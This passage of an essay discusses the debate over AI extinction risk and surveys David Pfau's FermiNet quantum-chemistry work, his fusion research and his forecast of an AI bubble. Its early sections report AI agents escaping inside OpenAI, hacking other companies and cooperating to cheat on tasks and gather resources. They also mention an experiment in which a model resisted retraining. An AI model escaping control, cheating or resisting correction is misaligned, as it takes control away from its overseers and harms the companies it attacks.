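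The technical core of the essay is an attack on the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think it therefore resembles a person's upbringing more than it resembles evolution, and upbringing is fairly predictable. Raise a child where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, they write, and the child will think so too. (Medieval Europe ran something like this experiment, and its merchants became very good at designing loans that did not look like loans.)

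One commenter replied that this control is less fine than it sounds. Developers choose a scoring rule and a method of updating the network, both simple enough to fit in a strand of DNA, but they don't set the individual connections by hand. The commenter neglects the training data, however, which contain an immense amount of information about how people behave and what they value. The underlying disagreement is about whether good behaviour learned from those examples would carry over to a situation with no examples, such as having the power to take over the world.

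Barnett and colleagues doubt that such a situation would arrive suddenly. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot conquer the planet, and say AI systems will pass through a similar intermediate stage. Developers can find and fix problems during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A commenter replied that early humans were cleverer than other animals for a very long time without dominating them, until *Homo sapiens* spread across the globe. On this view, a long intermediate stage can still end abruptly, with no warning that the last safe moment has come.

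One commenter put the chance that a single being would dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 per cent, admitted that this was a guess, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for AI. Since someone who bets on doom may not be alive to collect, his opponent suggested taking the money now and paying it back with interest in 2035 if the world was still recognisable.

Events in 2026 provided evidence for both sides. Barnett and colleagues had written before these events that people rarely, if ever, caught an AI plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that in May 2026 agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet, and that by July they were hacking other companies. Swarms of them cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This is direct evidence that AI systems can seek power without anyone asking them to, though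 hacking companies is far from plotting extinction. The agents also debated, pressured one another and appointed leaders, which fits the theory of human-like drives rather well.

The episode counts more strongly against the idea of checkpoints. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the incident had been much worse than the first announcements implied. People can learn from failures in the middle ground, as Barnett and colleagues expect, but outsiders can't respond to a warning that a company has not yet shared.

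### Google DeepMind's position

Several leaders of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 extinction statement, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Lila Ibrahim, now its chief AI readiness officer. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports that Ibrahim still thinks it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk. When asked in August 2026 how likely extinction was, Ibrahim said "It's not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. She also would not endorse Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter by 2036.

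Ibrahim's "not zero" is a weak claim, since even Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction risk a global priority, say that extinction is not impossible. The 2023 statement goes further by ranking the danger beside nuclear war, but it gives no probability and does not endorse the four premises. Pfau could therefore reject the doom argument completely without contradicting Ibrahim's estimate. He would disagree with his employer's leaders only if he also thought the risk was too small to be a priority, and he has given no estimate of it.

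Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, is closer to Barnett and colleagues on one important point. He told Rob Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that he expected researchers to see problems coming. He said they can already work on supervising systems more capable than themselves and on understanding what happens inside a network. He was also unimpressed by a well-known Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to protect its values from retraining, because training had arguably taught it to do that. But he accepted that some risk remains when AI first becomes strong enough to take over, because AI that had behaved safely until then might stop doing so. Wiblin pressed him on this, arguing that success in aligning today's models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

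## Pfau's physics research and his doubts about the generative AI boom

Pfau has written far more about the physics of electrons than about superintelligence. His best-known work, FermiNet, is a neural network built only to find approximate solutions to the Schrödinger equation, which dates from the 1920s and which physicists can solve exactly for hydrogen and very few other systems.

### Why the equation is hard

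The Schrödinger equation determines the energy of the electrons in a molecule, and chemists need that energy to predict whether the molecule will hold together and how it will react. The equation's solution is the wavefunction, which assigns a positive or negative number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. Squaring that number gives the probability of finding the electrons in that arrangement.

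The electrons have too many possible arrangements to list. Each electron has three coordinates, so the 14 electrons of a silicon atom have 42 in total. A grid with 100 points along each of those 42 dimensions would have 10⁸⁴ points, more than the number of atoms in the universe, as Pfau and Spencer point out in *FermiNet* (2020), their plain-language account of the work. No one can solve for the electrons one at a time either, because they all repel one another.

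The oldest approximation assigns each electron its own orbital, a cloud of probability around the nuclei, and accounts only for the average effect of the other electrons. It gives the total energy to within about 0.5 per cent, but chemists need much greater accuracy. The electrons in butadiene have a total energy of almost 100,000 kilocalories per mole, while the energies of the molecule's possible shapes differ by about 1 kilocalorie per mole. A 0.5 per cent error is therefore about 500 times as large as that difference. The energy that the averaging misses is called the correlation energy, and more accurate methods are designed to recover it.

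### What happens when two electrons swap

Electrons are identical, so swapping two of them cannot change any probability. Since the probability is the square of the wavefunction, a swap must either leave the wavefunction unchanged or multiply it by −1. The sign changes for electrons and other fermions, the particles FermiNet is named after. If two electrons had the same position and the same spin, a magnetic property that is either up or down, swapping them would change nothing, yet the wavefunction would have to equal its own negative. It must then be zero, which means that two electrons with the same spin are never in the same place.

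An ordinary neural network would break this rule. Physicists usually enforce it with a determinant, which for two electrons and two orbitals, f and g, is:

ψ(1, 2) = f(1)g(2) − f(2)g(1)

Swapping electrons 1 and 2 reverses the expression's sign. For more electrons, the determinant combines the entries of a square table with one row per electron and one column per orbital. Swapping two electrons swaps two rows, which also reverses the sign.

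The weakness of this formula is that f(1) has the same value wherever electron 2 happens to be, although the two electrons repel each other. Chemists usually compensate by adding up many determinants, sometimes millions. But the sign rule doesn't require orbitals to be so simple, as Pfau, Spencer and colleagues observed in *Ab-Initio Solution of the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation with Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Each orbital can depend on every electron:

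ψ(1, 2) = f(1; 2)g(2; 1) − f(2; 1)g(1; 2)

Swapping 1 and 2 still reverses the sign. With three or more electrons, reordering the electrons after the semicolon must also make no difference.

FermiNet meets that condition by averaging, because an average is the same in any order. It has a stream of numbers for each electron and smaller streams for pairs of electrons. Each electron's stream starts with the electron's position relative to each nucleus. At every layer, the network averages the streams for each spin and feeds the averages back into each electron's stream. After four layers, the streams produce the orbitals, which go into 16 determinants. The network has about 700,000 adjustable numbers.

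### Training without an answer key

The training relies on the variational principle, under which no trial wavefunction can have an average energy below the true lowest energy, called the ground-state energy. A lower energy is therefore always a better answer, and the training does not require knowing the right answer in advance.

Hydrogen shows how this works. Take the trial function exp(−ar), where r is the electron's distance from the nucleus and a controls how quickly the cloud fades. In hartrees, the usual unit for such calculations, the energy of motion is a²/2 and the energy of attraction to the nucleus is −a, so:

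E(a) = a²/2 − a

A guess of a = 0.8 gives an energy of 0.32 − 0.80 = −0.48. A guess of 1.2 also gives −0.48. The energy is lowest at a = 1, where it equals −0.5, the exact answer for hydrogen.

FermiNet has 700,000 numbers to adjust instead of one, and no formula gives its average energy. The program therefore samples arrangements of the electrons, with probabilities given by the wavefunction squared, and averages their "local energy". The sampling noise shrinks as the wavefunction improves. In the hydrogen example, the local energy is −a²/2 + (a − 1)/r. When a is 0.8, it varies with r and averages −0.48, but when a is 1, the second term vanishes and every sample gives exactly −0.5.

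The program then changes the network's numbers to lower the average, moves the sampled electrons and repeats. A standard run does this 200,000 times, with 4,096 electron arrangements each time. Unlike a language model, which needs an enormous amount of human writing, FermiNet needs only the positions and charges of the nuclei and generates its own samples.

For the first 1,000 steps, however, the program pushes FermiNet's orbitals towards a rough solution based on averaging, which standard chemistry software provides. Without this start, large calculations often failed numerically. The rough solution is also calculated from first principles, so the training uses no experimental data.

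### How accurate it is

Pfau and colleagues used the same design for every molecule and reported how much of the correlation energy it recovered:

| Molecule | Electrons | Correlation energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium hydride | 4 | 99.94% |
| Nitrogen | 14 | 99.36% |
| Ethene | 16 | 99.16% |
| Ozone | 24 | 98.42% |
| Ethanol | 26 | 97.36% |
| Bicyclobutane | 30 | 96.94% |

Chemists usually count a calculation as correct if its error is within 1 kilocalorie per mole. FermiNet achieved this for every atom from lithium to neon and for several small molecules, including methane and ammonia. For bicyclobutane, the missing 3 per cent comes to about 20 kilocalories per mole, well above that limit. Some of that error would cancel in a comparison between two shapes of the same molecule, but a chemist could not assume that enough of it would.

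FermiNet's clearest advantage was on molecules far from their stable shape. Coupled cluster, the method usually treated as the standard of accuracy, works well on stable molecules but badly on stretched bonds. For four hydrogen atoms at the corners of a rectangle, the exact energy is highest when the rectangle is a square. Coupled cluster wrongly gives a minimum there, while FermiNet agrees almost perfectly with the exact calculation. FermiNet also did better than coupled cluster on a nitrogen molecule pulled apart.

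Doubling the number of electrons multiplies the computation needed for coupled cluster by about 128, and for a single FermiNet training step by at most about 16. This comparison favors FermiNet, since a larger molecule may also need a larger network and more training steps. In their review *Ab-initio quantum chemistry with neural-network wavefunctions*, Hermann, Spencer, Pfau and colleagues (2022) judged networks like FermiNet comparable to advanced conventional methods only for systems of up to a few dozen electrons.

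Pfau's group later replaced the averaging with self-attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words. The new network, Psiformer, improved the calculated energies of larger molecules by dozens of kilocalories per mole, according to Pfau's home page. Physicists still build on it, and *Variational Monte Carlo for Quantum Excited States via Nested Low-Rank Approximation* (2026) uses a Psiformer for every network.

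### Excited states and fractional charges

Light can kick a molecule's electrons into a higher-energy arrangement, or excited state, which matters for solar cells, LEDs and vision. Lowering the energy is no use for finding these states, because the training just slides back to the ground state. Pfau, Axelrod and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Computation of Quantum Excited States with Neural Networks*, which appeared in *Science* in 2024, solved this by using the determinant a second time. For two states it is:

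Ψ(A, B) = ψ₁(A)ψ₂(B) − ψ₁(B)ψ₂(A)

Here A and B are each an arrangement of all the molecule's electrons. If the two wavefunctions became identical, Ψ would be zero everywhere, so they cannot both settle into the ground state. Finding several states of one molecule becomes a search for the ground state of a larger imaginary system, a problem FermiNet's training already handles.

For the carbon dimer, a two-atom molecule found in comets, the method's average error against experiment was 4 thousandths of an electronvolt, compared with 20 thousandths for the best earlier method. (A photon of visible light carries roughly 2 to 3 electronvolts.) For one excitation of benzene, which has 42 electrons, Psiformer's error was 0.088 electronvolts, while an earlier neural network's error was 0.29 even after a correction. Oddly, the method missed one state of formaldehyde entirely, and Psiformer wrongly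 predicted that one state of hydrogen chloride does not absorb light.

In December 2025 Pfau announced work on electrons moving in a flat layer in a strong magnetic field. These electrons can collectively behave as if the layer contained particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. Physicists call these particles anyons. Moving one anyon around another can turn the wavefunction through an angle, instead of just keeping or reversing its sign. In *Extracting Anyon Statistics from Neural Network Fractional Quantum Hall States*, Perez Fadon, Pfau and colleagues (2025) calculated this angle from the electrons alone. Theory predicts 120 degrees for two anyons of the same type, and they got 119.2 and 121.2 degrees for the two types, with statistical errors of about 4.5 degrees.

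The answer was already known, so this was a test of the method. With eight electrons, the original network, FermiNet, gave a slightly worse energy than a formula the physicist Robert Laughlin wrote down in 1983, though Psiformer did better than both. The calculations took so much computer time that eight electrons was the maximum.

### Fusion

Pfau's fusion work concerns tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in a magnetic field. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the magnets of a Swiss tokamak. They trained it in simulation because the real machine runs only a few dozen times a day. The network could shape the plasma and even hold two separate plasmas at once, but the simulator did not cover the flow of heat, which determines how much energy fusion could produce. *TORAX* (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024), which Pfau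 co-wrote, presents a free simulator that covers heat flow. Other groups now use this simulator as a reference, and *TokaGrad* (2026), which describes a rival simulator, is one example.

### The bubble forecast

Pfau wrote on 4 April 2025, when Nvidia's shares were below $100, that in a generation people would remember an earlier moment as the "peak of the generative AI bubble". Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, so its share price is a rough gauge of how much investors expect from AI. But much of the fall in its price had nothing to do with AI, because President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days before and most shares were dropping.

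This was wrong as a prediction about share prices. Nvidia's shares reached their highest-ever close of $239.24 on 6 October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026). That was more than double their price on the day of Pfau's post.

Since October, Nvidia's share price has moved in Pfau's favour. By 19 November the shares had dropped to $145.98, according to EconoTimes's *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026). They recovered a little, then lost 7.81 per cent on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). An intraday price reported in 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) implies a close of about $139, which is 42 per cent below the record but still well above the price when Pfau wrote.

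Nvidia's shares have fallen even though its latest quarterly revenue, which EconoTimes gives as $115.8 billion, was more than twice the figure a year earlier. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the sell-off mainly to investors' doubts about whether the companies buying the chips can earn the money back. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, but Xinhua reports that it had hardly grown in two months and was nearly 20 per cent below the company's target.

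If the bubble is now bursting, Pfau was right that there was one but placed its peak at least 18 months too early. But he was predicting how people would remember the period, which nobody can check before the 2040s, and they may date the peak by the excitement of the time instead of by share prices.

Knowing whether generative AI is a bubble would tell us little about whether superintelligence is near. A LessWrong essay, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, points out that generative AI could transform the world while its makers fail to profit because they undercut one another's prices. The essay also argues that if there is a bubble, language models cannot be a quick path to AGI. These two claims fit together badly, because if competition can keep the price of a transformative product low, it could do the same to AGI.

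### Public research and the interview

In May 2025 Pfau posted that private work such as AlphaFold builds on public research. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, relied on structures that scientists had spent decades measuring and depositing in a public database. Pfau's own work supports the point, since FermiNet uses a sampling method from the 1960s and the anyon calculations ran partly on publicly funded supercomputers in Germany and Italy. The post is about who deserves credit and doesn't address whether AlphaFold or generative AI is overvalued.

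The outline of his interview on The Gradient Podcast mentions language models but not AGI. One heading, "LLMs as swiss-army knives", could be praise for their versatility or a complaint that they do no job especially well. The section on AI chips and "doubling down on transformers", the design behind language models, lasts about a minute and a half. The show notes also link to a post, which they do not attribute to Pfau, mocking the idea that language models can overcome their shortage of training data through self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself.

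### Are specialised networks an alternative to AGI?

FermiNet and AlphaFold might suggest that researchers could build narrow tools for scientific problems instead of AGI. FermiNet makes no plans and has no reason to resist being switched off, so the doom argument does not apply to it. If narrow tools could deliver most of the scientific benefits people expect from AGI, there would be much less reason to accept the risks of building it.

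Pfau does not make this argument in his available posts and papers. He and Spencer hope that chemists will be able to test new materials by computer before making them. On his home page, Pfau is especially excited that FermiNet found electrons forming a crystal without any prior information that one would form, and he sees this as a way to go from calculation to discovery. A person could share these ambitions for physics while either hoping for AGI or dreading it.

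*Building an AI Polymath* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, treats specialised and general AI models as complementary. It describes specialised models such as AlphaFold as knowledgeable but isolated, and general models as unable to reason from first principles about the physical world. It proposes an AGI that combines their strengths.

The claim about general models has held up poorly. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The AI supplied that proof for the "pure" theory, which covers the carriers of the force but leaves out the quarks they act on. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts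 grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The other half, a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

FermiNet could never have produced this proof, but it can calculate the energy of an ethanol molecule. A general-purpose model asked for that energy would do best to run a specialised program, and FermiNet's code is free to use. Narrow networks therefore look more like tools for general models than substitutes for them, which weakens the case for stopping at narrow AI. That case would be stronger if people only wanted AI to solve known equations better.

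The Yang–Mills proof also depended on other people's earlier research. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee, whose members included Michael Douglas and David Gross, said that OpenAI had not properly credited that research.
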